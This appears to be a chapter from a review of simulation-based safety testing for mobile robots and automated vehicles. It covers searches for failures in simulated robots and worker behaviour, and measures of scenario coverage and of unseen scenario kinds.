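A warehouse owner might want to know how often somebody steps out from the shelving within 2 m of a moving robot. If ten robots run 16 hours a day and this happens three times in the first 500 robot-hours, or about three days, the estimated rate is 0.006 per robot-hour. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0012 to 0.018. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate requires about 100 events, which would take about 104 days at the same rate.

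A large warehouse could do that, and its owner has an advantage over a carmaker because the measurements come from the building where the robots work. But the rate applies only to that building, and only until someone changes the shelving or hires untrained staff for Christmas. De Gelder's rate of 4.7 cut-ins per hour also came from a single route, but motorways are more alike than warehouses are.

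The count also comes too late to help the owner decide whether to introduce the robots. If it relies on the robots' own scanners, it leaves out encounters with people they failed to detect, which are the most dangerous. Ceiling cameras would record these encounters, but staff may object to the cameras. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for failures in robots, which they can do without knowing any rates.

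### Old faults in a simple simulator

A small company is more likely to test in simulation if a cheap simulator is good enough. Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017), in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, investigated whether such a simulator can reveal navigation bugs. They read through nearly 400 changes to the navigation software of Mana, an outdoor research robot, and found 33 bug fixes. They then asked whether a simulator with very simple physics, which ignored slipping and the forces between wheels and ground, could have revealed each bug.

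They reproduced 11 of the bugs, classed another 21 as reproducible in theory, and concluded that only one, which involved mechanical vibration as the robot turned on the spot, was impossible to reproduce. Of those 21, 11 were general programming errors, mostly memory leaks, which ordinary software tools can find. Some of the others affected a function that no longer existed or a sensor that the simulator lacked. The study is good evidence that many navigation faults do not depend on detailed physics, but it does not show how many unknown faults a simulator would find, because the sample contains only bugs that the developers had already noticed.

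The robot failed in various ways, such as turning on the spot forever, driving in circles until time ran out, or reaching its destination and reporting that it was blocked. The researchers' original test program detected only collisions, so it would have missed all of these failures. They proposed adding checks on each phase of the mission, sudden movements, what the robot does after reporting an error, and what it perceives. Such checks take more work for robots than for cars because robots have no highway code to supply some of them.

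### A weeding robot in virtual fields

In *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers then compared simulation with field tests of a commercial robot. The robot, Oz, is a 120 kg machine from the French company Naïo that weeds between rows of vegetables at 0.4 m/s. It follows the rows with a laser scanner. At the end of each row, it uses cameras to find red stakes that guide its U-turn.

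Naïo usually ran a single simulated mission before taking new software to a field. Its engineers had tried to model how the wheels interact with soil, but even a powerful workstation could not run the model, so they simulated the wheels as plain cylinders without friction.

The researchers generated fields in two steps. A program first drew values for 15 parameters, such as the number of rows, their spacing and the roughness of the ground, under rules that kept the values consistent. It then built a field from these values, placing each plant slightly out of line and leaving gaps where plants had failed to grow. The first step is like drawing from a logical scenario. The second adds details that the parameters do not fix, so the same values can produce different fields.

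Another program checked whether Oz weeded the rows in the right order, avoided plants and stakes, stayed within the field, made its U-turns in five to seven manoeuvres, and stopped promptly after reporting an error. The researchers tested Oz five times in each of 80 fields, which took about 24 hours. Oz failed 192 of the 400 runs.

Repeated runs in the same field often gave different results. Oz passed all five runs in 32 fields, failed all five in 25, and had mixed results in 23. Passing all five runs is weak evidence that a field is safe, because if Oz fails there 20% of the time, five runs will miss the problem 33% of the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

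*Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation*, a follow-up study of the agricultural weeding robot Oz, examines how many repeated runs are worthwhile and how repetition compares with testing in more varied worlds. The figures for Oz suggest that varying the field works better for engineers who only want to find a failure. Five runs in one randomly chosen field find no failure 40% of the time, compared with about 4% (0.52⁵) for one run in each of five random fields. Repetition is more useful once engineers have found a failure and want to know whether a repair has worked.

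Meanwhile, Naïo tested the same software outdoors in five sessions, and the researchers did not see the results until they had analysed their own. The table leaves out one possible problem that nobody had diagnosed.

| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns that end in the wrong place or direction | Found | Found |
| Wrong heading after losing sight of the row | Found | Found |
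| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found after adding a check |
| Seeing one red stake as two | Found | Missed |
| Skidding | Found | Missed |
| U-turns that need more space than allowed | Missed | Found |
| Late stop after an error | Did not occur | False alarm |
| Excessive speed downhill | Did not occur | False alarm |

Robert and colleagues conclude that simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field. It revealed three of the five, but one of those only through a check they added after seeing the field results. The simulated images were too clean to cause double vision, and the simplified wheels could not skid realistically. Simulation also produced two false alarms, one caused by the simplified physics and the other by a mistake in the simulator's code.

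The most valuable result was finding the U-turn fault, which contributed to 75% of the failed runs. Naïo's single simulated mission had not revealed it, and the company eventually rewrote the whole function. A day of random tests would have exposed the fault before the robot was taken out for field trials. The overall failure rate of 48% is a poor guide to performance on real farms, because the virtual ground was rougher than most fields and the researchers did not weight parameter values by how often they occur.

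### Hazardous behaviour by workers

In a factory, the least predictable part of a scenario is often a person. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) describes a simulated workplace in which a fixed robot arm moves parts across a table. A laser scanner and a light curtain stop the arm when somebody approaches. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the sensors must detect the person at a distance of at least 0.8 m plus the person's reach.

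The researchers planted three flaws, one at a time: a scanner zone that was too narrow, an arm that stuck out into a maintenance bay, and a missing piece of fence. The simulated worker could make 30 different movements, such as walking forward while leaning left. With eight movements per attempt, there are 30⁸ (about 656 billion) possible sequences.

To search them, Huck and colleagues used the tree search from Lee's adaptive stress testing. It builds a tree in which each branch is a movement, and tries the branches that have led to danger more often. The reward after each movement is

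e^*v* / (*d*² + 1),

where *d* is the distance between worker and robot and *v* is the speed of the arm's fastest joint. With distances in metres and a speed of 1 m/s, moving from 2 m away to 0.5 m away raises the reward from 0.54 to 2.2.

Each search could make up to 200 attempts. Random movements exposed the planted flaw in 14 of 30 searches, and two versions of the tree search exposed it in 28 and 29. On average, the tree searches needed about 30% to 53% as many attempts as random movements. They succeeded more often partly because the reward rises smoothly as the worker gets closer, much as the gap in a cut-in changes smoothly. Huck and colleagues left out the part of Lee's reward that favours likely events, because they wanted to find even improbable hazards. Engineers still have to decide which of the worker movements found this way are reasonably foreseeable.

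A year later, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) brought likelihood back indirectly. The simulated worker's correct routine is to fetch a part, wait for a driverless vehicle to pass, return and put the part in front of a robot arm. Each of the routine's six steps could be any of four actions, which gives 4⁶ (4,096) sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up, left 266. The software then counted how many basic errors (adding, omitting, replacing or swapping a step) separated each sequence from the correct routine.

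The search first simulated sequences at normal walking speed, starting with those closest to the routine. It then varied the walking speed and the position of the part in the riskiest sequences to make them riskier. A collision counted as hazardous if its force exceeded 70% of the limit for the part of the body it hit. The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences found in ten searches.

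| Method | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Riskiest sequences first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Random choice favouring risky sequences | 11.9 | 23.7 |

The guided search beat random testing only with the larger budget, probably because its first stage received 60% of the simulations. With a budget of 300 simulations, the first stage could try only 180 of the 266 sequences, which left 120 simulations for the second stage. With 500, the first stage tried every sequence once and left 234. The third method did worse than random testing with both budgets because it wasted simulations on sequences with little risk.

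With 300 simulations, the sequences found by the "riskiest first" method averaged 2.6 errors, compared with 3.0 for random testing. This is a modest advantage if workers are more likely to make two mistakes than three. Counting errors lets engineers roughly rank sequences by plausibility without exposure data, but it treats every single mistake, such as forgetting to wait for a vehicle, as equally likely. As in the earlier study, the researchers had planted the flaws, and in their simple model the worker always stayed on the expected walking path.

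### Generators for rooms and people

Building a virtual workplace by hand takes time, so researchers have written tools to assemble one from parts. GzScenic connects Scenic, the scenario language described earlier, to Gazebo. An engineer lists the objects and says where they may go, for example a bookshelf against one wall and a lamp anywhere in a corner. The tool works out how much floor each object covers, Scenic finds an arrangement without overlaps, and GzScenic then writes the files that Gazebo needs. It can also place the robot's starting point and destinations.

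GzScenic supports all but 12 of the 283 object models that come with Gazebo. Its main limitation is that the objects it places cannot move, so it cannot simulate a person stepping into a warehouse aisle. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos et al., 2025) mentions a later pair of languages, one for describing floor plans and one for varying details such as obstacle size. It notes that such tools produce varied environments but do not direct the variation towards failures.

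*Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, 2025) uses a vision-language model to generate human behaviour intended to make a robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics violate its safety or functional requirements. In simulation, these scenarios made the robot's behaviour more variable than the comparison method did. This may help engineers notice uncertain behaviour, but a robot can vary its route widely without endangering anyone.

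### Obstacle layouts for an inspection robot

Khatiri and colleagues introduced search-based testing into daily work at ANYbotics, a Zurich company that makes a four-legged robot for inspecting industrial sites. Adapting Surrealist, a tool they had built for drones, took them three months and about 600 lines of new code.

An evolutionary search started with five simple layouts in which the robot had to walk 10 m past boxes, cylinders or walls. The search moved, resized and rotated these obstacles, favouring layouts that brought the robot closer to them. A test could end in success, a timeout or a safety stop, in which a separate safety function halted the robot because a collision was imminent.

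The search produced 429 tests against one experimental navigation algorithm. The researchers ran the same tests on a newer algorithm, then generated another 422 against it. The table shows how often each algorithm succeeded.

| Starting layout | Older algorithm | Newer algorithm, same tests | Newer algorithm, its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 39.2% | 81.1% | 72.5% |
| Two offset boxes | 42.1% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
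| Straight corridor | 37.5% | 75.0% | 64.7% |
| Two cylinders | 75.0% | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% | 48.1% | 34.8% |
| All successes | 40.3% | 71.2% | 68.3% |
| All safety stops | 42.2% | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The older algorithm had most trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. Sometimes it steered the robot too close to an obstacle and triggered a safety stop. At other times it did not enter a gap that was wide enough, and ran out of time searching for another route. In one L-shaped corridor, it came within 3 cm of the corner before the safety function stopped the robot, whereas the newer algorithm took a wider turn and kept 10 cm away.

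Comparing both algorithms on the same 429 tests favours the newer one, because the search had tuned those tests to the older one's weaknesses. Comparing each algorithm on tests generated against it is fairer, and the difference is still large (40.3% against 68.3%). With the offset boxes, the newer algorithm unexpectedly did better on tests generated against it than on those generated against the older one. The search did bring it closer to obstacles, and its safety stops rose from none to 8.3%, but its timeouts fell from about 31% to 2%. Because the search rewards closeness to obstacles, it does not favour tests that make the robot too cautious to move.

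ANYbotics then used the tool for six months to test its released software and four candidate replacements. The test results are confidential, but eight engineers, three of whom had used the tool directly, answered a survey. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half found its tests harder than their usual hand-written ones. 37% reported a significant gain in efficiency over existing methods, while half said the main benefit was automation rather than speed. All eight chose regression testing (repeating old tests on new software) as a valuable use.

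One engineer "would not release" new navigation software without these tests. Another said Surrealist had already produced every failure they had seen. But field tests of the released version revealed two new types of failure, and the team had to ask for simulated tests of them. The engineers also wanted the tests to include sensor noise, moving obstacles and shapes less regular than boxes and cylinders. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that the tool is useful in development, but a survey of eight people at the company that adopted it can't show how many dangerous failures remain.

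### Two language models and one simulated room

At the University of York, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to write the layouts. Their simulated robot must visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order, without hitting obstacles. It senses its surroundings with seven forward-facing laser beams and learned to navigate by trial and error in 15 million random layouts. The test procedure runs on one laptop, so a small company can use it without sending confidential designs to a cloud service:

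1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes four layouts as structured text.
2. A second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it.
3. Ordinary software checks the format and repairs simple mistakes.
4. The simulator runs the robot 50 times in each layout and counts successes, collisions and tiles visited.
5. If the robot succeeded 45 times or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or reached less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a variation on the layout. Otherwise it writes a new one that differs from recent layouts.

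The researchers chose two different models because a single model gave biased critiques of its own output. The fixed rule in step 5 serves as the selection step of an evolutionary search, and the language model replaces random changes to the parameters.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 obstacle layouts from a language model with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in layouts with 1 to 10 random obstacles and 79.6% in those with 5 to 10. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the language model's layouts. In one of the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. A revised version, meant to leave a clear path out, reduced collisions to 89 but raised timeouts from 2 to 15.

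The comparison does not show that the language model is good at arranging obstacles, because the model usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts varied across the whole range. Some of the model's layouts broke the rules by including more than 10 obstacles. The number of tiles matters because a robot with a 99% chance of reaching each tile correctly would complete 10 tiles 90% of the time but 20 tiles only 82% of the time. A fairer baseline would place 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random.

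The researchers were puzzled that the robot typically earned a higher reward in the language model's layouts even though it failed more often. The number of tiles may also explain this. The robot gained one point for each correct tile and lost a small fraction of a point for each step, so a successful run with 20 tiles earned about twice as much as one with 10. Hodge and colleagues suspect instead that some revisions made difficult layouts too easy, which may also be true.

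The model's descriptions did not reliably indicate how difficult a layout was. It described one layout as blocking the most direct routes and requiring complex planning, but the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision. The model's layouts also covered less of the room than the random ones, with obstacles often in circles, lines or T-shapes. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both model-generated and random layouts.

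The robot had trained with five movable obstacles of size 1, but the tests used up to 10 with sizes up to 3, so many failures may only show that it had not trained for such rooms. The researchers also list blocked tiles, with gaps narrower than the robot, among the conditions that expose its weaknesses. No navigator could reach such a tile without moving an obstacle, so this failure is equivalent to an unavoidable crash. The robot is still at fault, however, because it cannot recognise that it is boxed in and may push an obstacle out of the way.

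So far, the method has been used to test one learned navigator in one simulated room where only the robot moved. Hodge and colleagues plan to add moving obstacles and to try the layouts with physical robots.

### Which car methods carry over

Methods for finding failures in autonomous vehicles transfer well to mobile robots. Engineers can describe a warehouse encounter at the functional, logical and concrete levels, draw parameters at random, and search for the worst values, much as they do for a vehicle cut-in. Checking whether a failure was avoidable is as necessary for robots as for vehicles. Pass criteria need more work, because people may touch a robot deliberately or harmlessly. The force limits that Huck and colleagues used are a better measure of harm than a count of every contact.

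Methods that depend on a large shared dataset transfer poorly from vehicles to mobile robots. There are no recordings of robots among people that could be used to train a general traffic model for warehouses, and there is no accepted equivalent of the "competent driver" benchmark for robots. Importance sampling is mathematically valid for any machine, but it requires a probability density of real encounters, which the warehouse owner does not have.

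Because the robot moves slowly, its owner can instead assume that somebody will step out at every gap. A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² can travel at up to 1.5 m/s and still stop in time if it can detect a person 1.2 m ahead. If the shelving hides people until they are 0.6 m away, the limit falls to about 0.97 m/s. The owner can calculate these limits without knowing how often people step out. Somebody could still walk into the side of the robot.

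At the lower speed, the robot takes about 41 seconds to travel a 40 m aisle instead of 27. Most warehouses could accept that delay in a few busy aisles, whereas a car that slowed for every conceivable cut-in would be useless on a motorway. To avoid the 14-second delay in every aisle, an owner would still have to measure exposure to show that people rarely step out.

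## Measuring what the tests have covered, since 2015

Coverage is the degree to which a set of tests represents the situations in the operational design domain, by a stated measure. A figure such as 95% means little without the measure, because it could answer any of four questions. Suppose a warehouse owner has tested a robot and also recorded a month of its work with ceiling cameras:

- Did the tests include every condition on the list, such as wet floors, dim light and heavy loads?
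- Did they include the combinations, such as a heavy load on a wet floor in dim light?
- Did the engineers use everything in the recordings, or did they skip encounters that fitted none of their categories?
- Is the list itself complete, or does it leave out something, such as loose plastic wrap on the floor?

Engineers can answer the questions about conditions, combinations and recordings by counting, but they can only estimate whether the list is complete, because that depends on things nobody has written down.

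### Situation coverage

Software engineers have long measured what share of a program's code their tests run. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) point out that this is a poor guide to how well the tests cover a robot's surroundings. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, three tests can run all of its weather code without revealing that it has no code for snow. They propose instead measuring the share of external situations that the tests cover.

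Testers must be able to calculate a coverage measure as a percentage and reach 100% in practice. This rules out the share of faults found, because nobody knows the total, and the share of all possible road maps tested, because there are far too many to test.

In their example, a simulated car drives through a road network in which roads can leave a junction in only four directions. That allows 2⁴ − 1, or 15, junction shapes, including dead ends. The car must also meet four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If testers count junction shapes and road users separately, they have 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If they require every kind of road user at every junction shape, they have 15 × 4 = 60. Situation coverage is the share of these items that the tests have covered.

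Ticking a box after one test assumes that everything in the box is equivalent for testing, which Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis. They describe a fault that would violate this assumption, in which the car pulls out while a lorry is turning because its software does not allow for the lorry's length. This happens only if the two arrive from certain directions at certain moments, so a tester can tick the box for lorries at that junction without finding the fault. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest several varied runs per box. They also prefer to tick a box only if the car actually met the lorry at the junction, not just because there was a lorry on the map.

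There is only weak evidence that situation coverage finds more faults than random test generation. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared the two methods on a simple simulated car with planted faults. They performed similarly, with situation coverage very slightly ahead. A later comparison at a simulated junction found no advantage for situation coverage.

One reason may be that random tests tick most boxes anyway. If 60 boxes are equally likely, 180 random tests tick about 95% of them. Situation coverage should help more when random generation rarely reaches some boxes. Engineers can also use it to check tests produced another way, which Alexander and colleagues thought might be its most valuable use.

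Alexander has since worked on similar methods for other machines. Lesage and Alexander start from a safety analysis of a cobot, an industrial robot that works beside people, and use situations to choose which of its practically infinite configurations to simulate. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) generates varied test cases for a drone in a mine and monitors each run for safety violations.

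### Combinations of conditions

The 60 boxes pair each junction with each road user. With more conditions, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, and a common compromise is *t*-way coverage. It requires every combination of values of any *t* parameters to appear in at least one test. If there are *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number of combinations to include is

[*k*! / (*t*! (*k* − *t*)!)] × *v*^*t*,

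and coverage is the share of these that the tests contain. For the warehouse robot, three conditions with two values each give 8 full combinations but 12 pairs, and four tests include all 12 pairs:

| Test | Floor | Light | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Bright | None |
| 2 | Dry | Dim | Heavy |
| 3 | Wet | Bright | Heavy |
| 4 | Wet | Dim | None |

The savings grow quickly. The ten-parameter cut-in described earlier has 10 billion combinations but only 4,500 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and ordinary software can usually find a set of fewer than 200 that does so. Covering every triple takes at least 1,000 tests.

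Pairwise testing can miss failures that require more than two conditions. If the robot hits someone only when it carries a heavy load on a wet floor in dim light, it still passes all four tests in the table. The foggy tunnel scenario that Kramer and colleagues derived from their fault tree combines at least three conditions, so a pairwise test set would include it only by chance.

*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimates how many scenarios would correspond to the distance required in road testing, and how many scenarios developers could realistically simulate. The two numbers differ by about a factor of ten, and the paper suggests that other methods of reducing the work could close this gap.

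### Share of the parameter range

Gap and closing speed are continuous, so testers cannot tick off every value. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, instead treat the parameter ranges as a space with a volume. The volume *V* is the product of the widths of all the continuous ranges, multiplied by the number of combinations of any discrete values. Each test stands for a small block around it, extending a tolerance *w*ᵢ on either side in each continuous parameter. The block's volume is

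*V*₀ = 2*w*₁ × 2*w*₂ × … × 2*w*ₙ,

and full coverage takes *V* / *V*₀ tests, rounded up. Coverage is the volume of the blocks that passed, divided by *V*.

With tolerances of ±2.5 m and ±2.5 km/h, fully covering cut-ins with gaps from 5 to 60 m and closing speeds from 0 to 50 km/h takes (55 × 50) / (5 × 5), or 110 tests. Testing on both dry and wet roads doubles this to 220. Halving both tolerances multiplies the number of tests by four, and with ten continuous parameters, halving every tolerance would multiply it by 1,024.

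The weakness is that the whole result depends on the tolerance, which engineers choose. One of the 110 tests has a gap of 12.5 m and represents gaps from 10 to 15 m. In that test, at a closing speed of 36 km/h and with half a second to react, the ego vehicle must brake at 6.7 m/s². At a gap of 10 m it would need 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can manage, but the whole block would count as safe because the vehicle passed the test at its centre. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) raises the same doubt about sampling in general.

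Zhao and colleagues assume that the industry can agree on how much each test represents, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They also note that engineers must separately confirm which blocks contain only unavoidable crashes. Volume also doesn't measure exposure, so a tester could cover 95% of the volume and leave out the 5% in which most real cut-ins occur.

### Sorting recorded drives with a tree

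Developers with recorded drives can check which combinations the recordings contain. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) divides recorded drives into segments, such as one passage through a junction, and uses logical rules to detect features in each. For example, a car counts as being in a junction if the road it is on is part of one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian counts as crossing if they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 m ahead.

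The features form a tree, which rules out many impossible combinations, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road. Each combination the tree allows is a scenario class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number possible. If a left turn, oncoming traffic and a crossing pedestrian can each be present or absent, there are eight classes, and one recorded segment covers one of the eight, or 12.5%.

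Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute simulations in Carla and analysed each one from every vehicle's viewpoint. This gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving from just over eight hours of simulated traffic. They measured coverage with the full tree and with parts of it.

| Features included | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Road layout and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
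| Other road users | 72% |
| Road layout, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Everything | 26% |

The same recordings therefore have a coverage of 100% or 26%, depending on how much the description includes. More recording would raise the lowest figure only slowly, because common situations keep recurring. When the researchers combined road layout, signs and other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments.

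The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many for anyone to review, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five, including overtaking paired with a lane change, and a stop sign paired with heavy traffic. This list is more useful to a test engineer than the 26%, because the engineer can create a test for each entry. Some of the gaps may come from the simulator, since its cars rarely overtook.

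### More than 200,000 motorway scenarios

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish between whether the scenarios include everything relevant in the operational design domain and whether they include everything relevant in the driving recordings.

The researchers used highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle in turn, and software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. The most common was following a car at a steady speed (102,308), and the least common was merging between two vehicles (819). They gave each scenario tags from a list of 18 that describe the types, positions, relative speeds and actions of the surrounding vehicles.

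To measure coverage of the domain, they counted the scenarios *N*(*L*, *C*) in each category *C* with each tag *L*:

coverage(*n*) = [1 / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)] × Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)).

The sum covers all 180 pairs of tag and category, and a pair contributes fully once it has *n* scenarios. With *n* = 10, coverage was 100%, but some pairs barely had enough scenarios. For example, only 12 scenarios combined the ego vehicle changing lane ahead of another vehicle with a nearby vehicle moving to the right. With *n* = 100, nine pairs fall short and coverage drops to about 96.6%.

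The 100% means that each of the 18 tags occurs at least ten times in each of the ten categories. The figure describes a database and does not show that any car has been tested. It also does not cover combinations of tags, such as a lorry cutting in while a faster car passes on the left. None of the tags describe weather, light or the road surface. If the researchers added a tag for rain and no scenario had it, coverage would fall to 180/190, or 94.7%, with the same recordings. De Gelder and colleagues expect a real application to need many more tags and categories.

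To measure how much of the recordings they had used, they calculated the share of moments that belonged to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either there was no other vehicle nearby or none was doing anything in the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing the ten categories with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also raise it to 100%, but those two categories would be useless for testing. The figure can also rise because software detects scenarios that never happened.

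Measuring the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario was more revealing than counting moments. The share was 100% for vehicles in the same lane up to 10 m ahead, but much lower when the researchers included vehicles behind. Only one of the ten categories involved a vehicle that stayed behind the ego vehicle throughout, so the catalogue could easily omit a car approaching too fast from the rear. A stricter version measures the share of time for which each nearby vehicle is part of a scenario. A lorry that stays close for ten seconds but belongs to a scenario for only four of them then counts as 0.4 instead of 1.

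The two aims conflict because adding categories accounts for more of the recordings, but some of those categories will be rare, which makes it harder to find ten examples of every tag in each. De Gelder and colleagues do not say how high either figure should be.

### Labelling a whole fleet's recordings

Simple rules work well for sorting motorway traffic filmed from above, but city recordings are harder to sort. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained to sort them for the American company Nuro, using 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from its automated vehicles. The labels are 68 types of conflict between road users, such as turning across another vehicle's path, taken from an American study of human driving.

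A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000. SCOUT learned to reproduce those labels from numbers the vehicle's perception software had already calculated. It takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. SCOUT scored 0.80 and the vision-language model 0.84 on a measure that combines how many labels are correct with how many conflicts the software finds, where 1 is perfect.

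That is good enough to show which common conflicts a fleet meets most often, but not to show that it has met a rare one. Suppose a conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the software wrongly reports it in 0.1% of them. The developer would find 90 apparent examples and count the conflict as covered. A person should therefore check the examples of rare types, which is feasible because there are few. SCOUT also relies on the vehicle's own perception, so it may have little information about a conflict if the perception software missed the other road user.

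### A variable that nobody listed

All these measures divide what testers have covered by what somebody has described. Suppose all 110 cut-in tests pass, giving 100% coverage of gap and closing speed. An engineer then adds a variable for what the other car is towing: nothing, a caravan, a horsebox or a boat. There are now 440 blocks, and the same tests cover 25% of them. The original 100% figure could not have shown that trailers were missing. The measures also discourage careful description of the domain, because it lowers the developer's score.

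The European project SUNRISE developed a common framework for assessing automated vehicles. In the project's review of scenario measures, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) distinguish six types: completeness, coverage, criticality, diversity, exposure and complexity. Coverage measures how widely the scenarios span the domain, while completeness measures whether each description contains enough detail. They found that completeness gets the least attention of the six and has no agreed definition.

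How much detail a description needs depends on the system. In their example, the description must include the colour of the vehicle ahead only if the system responds to it. This is a sensible rule, but engineers may not know what a neural network responds to. Few people would have listed clothing colour as a test condition, but Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

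Testers can sometimes detect a missing variable from inconsistent results. If a car brakes for some pedestrians but not others in situations with the same description, either its behaviour is partly random or it is responding to something the description omits. Testers will notice this only if they run several tests per box and let everything else vary, so one test per box is a poor policy even when it gives 100% coverage.

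### Estimating what is still unseen

Recordings also contain some evidence about kinds of scenario that have not yet appeared. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the search for these kinds as a coupon collector's problem, like completing a set of cards from random packets. They assume that one kind remains unseen and that each new scenario has probability *p* of being that kind. They then calculate how many scenarios a developer must record to have seen every kind at least once with probability *τ*.

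They used simulation because there is no exact formula for the general case. If the unseen kind is much rarer than all the others, however, the answer is close to

*S* = −ln(1 − *τ*) / *p*,

which has the same form as the RAND calculation for deaths. For *p* = 0.0001 and *τ* = 99%, it gives about 46,100 scenarios. The simulations gave between 45,900 and 46,600 for three of the four sets of frequencies they tried, whether these contained 6, 15 or 45 known kinds. The fourth needed about 63,900 because it already included 15 kinds almost as rare as the unseen one.

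In one example, a developer has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 kinds, enough to be fairly confident that no further kind has a probability of 0.0001 or more. For a probability of 0.00001, the developer would need about 513,000 scenarios. But the calculation allows for only one unseen kind. If there were 100 kinds with a probability of 0.0001 each, each would have a 1% chance of not appearing in 46,100 scenarios, and the chance of missing at least one would be about 63%.

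The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, avoids this assumption by estimating the total probability of all unseen kinds. If *N*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in *N* scenarios, the probability that the next scenario is of a new kind is about

*N*₁ / *N*.

The reason is that a recorded scenario differs in kind from all the others only if it is the sole example of its kind. If 40 kinds appear exactly once in 200,000 scenarios, this is true of 40 scenarios, so about 0.02% of further encounters should be of a new kind. If another 20 kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.01 percentage points.

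An estimated one encounter in 5,000 (0.02%) would be of a new kind. highD contains roughly five scenarios per kilometre, so at that rate a car would have such an encounter about every 1,000 km. The estimate does not show what the new kinds are, how dangerous they might be, or whether there is one or thousands.

The estimate also depends on how the recordings are categorized. The rarest of de Gelder's ten motorway categories occurs 819 times, so no category appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. The researchers chose the categories in advance and their software looked for nothing else, so this zero does not show that motorways have no other kinds of scenario. The estimate is useful only if developers let unusual recordings form new categories instead of forcing them into the nearest existing one.

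Both calculations assume that scenarios are independent and that future driving will have the same mix of scenarios as the recordings, but neither assumption is quite true. If a drone films one car going the wrong way and the software counts the event from the viewpoint of 30 other cars, a unique event appears 30 times and drops out of *N*₁, which makes the estimate too low. Counting each event only once helps correct this.

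Estimates of how many encounters will be of unseen kinds are less reliable in a new city or season. If a developer has recorded only in summer and 30% of winter driving takes place on snow, at least 30% of winter encounters may be new, however small the summer estimate was. Hauer and colleagues write that recording more in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what is common in the mountains. A developer with data from several cities can check for this problem by leaving one city out and measuring what share of its scenarios are of kinds unseen in the others. If that share is 2% when the original estimate was 0.02%, the developer cannot rely on the original estimate when entering another city.

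### Many rare events

Even an accurate estimate that little remains unseen may not be reassuring. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. With details from the later essay on edge cases, the argument goes as follows:

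1. Traffic contains a huge number of rare situations, many of them unusual combinations of ordinary things.
2. Each is so rare that it is probably missing from the training data and the tests.
3. Together they are common enough to matter, which is what statisticians mean by a heavy tail.
4. An automated system may handle a situation badly if its training did not prepare it.
5. Fixing one such failure leaves nearly all the others in place.

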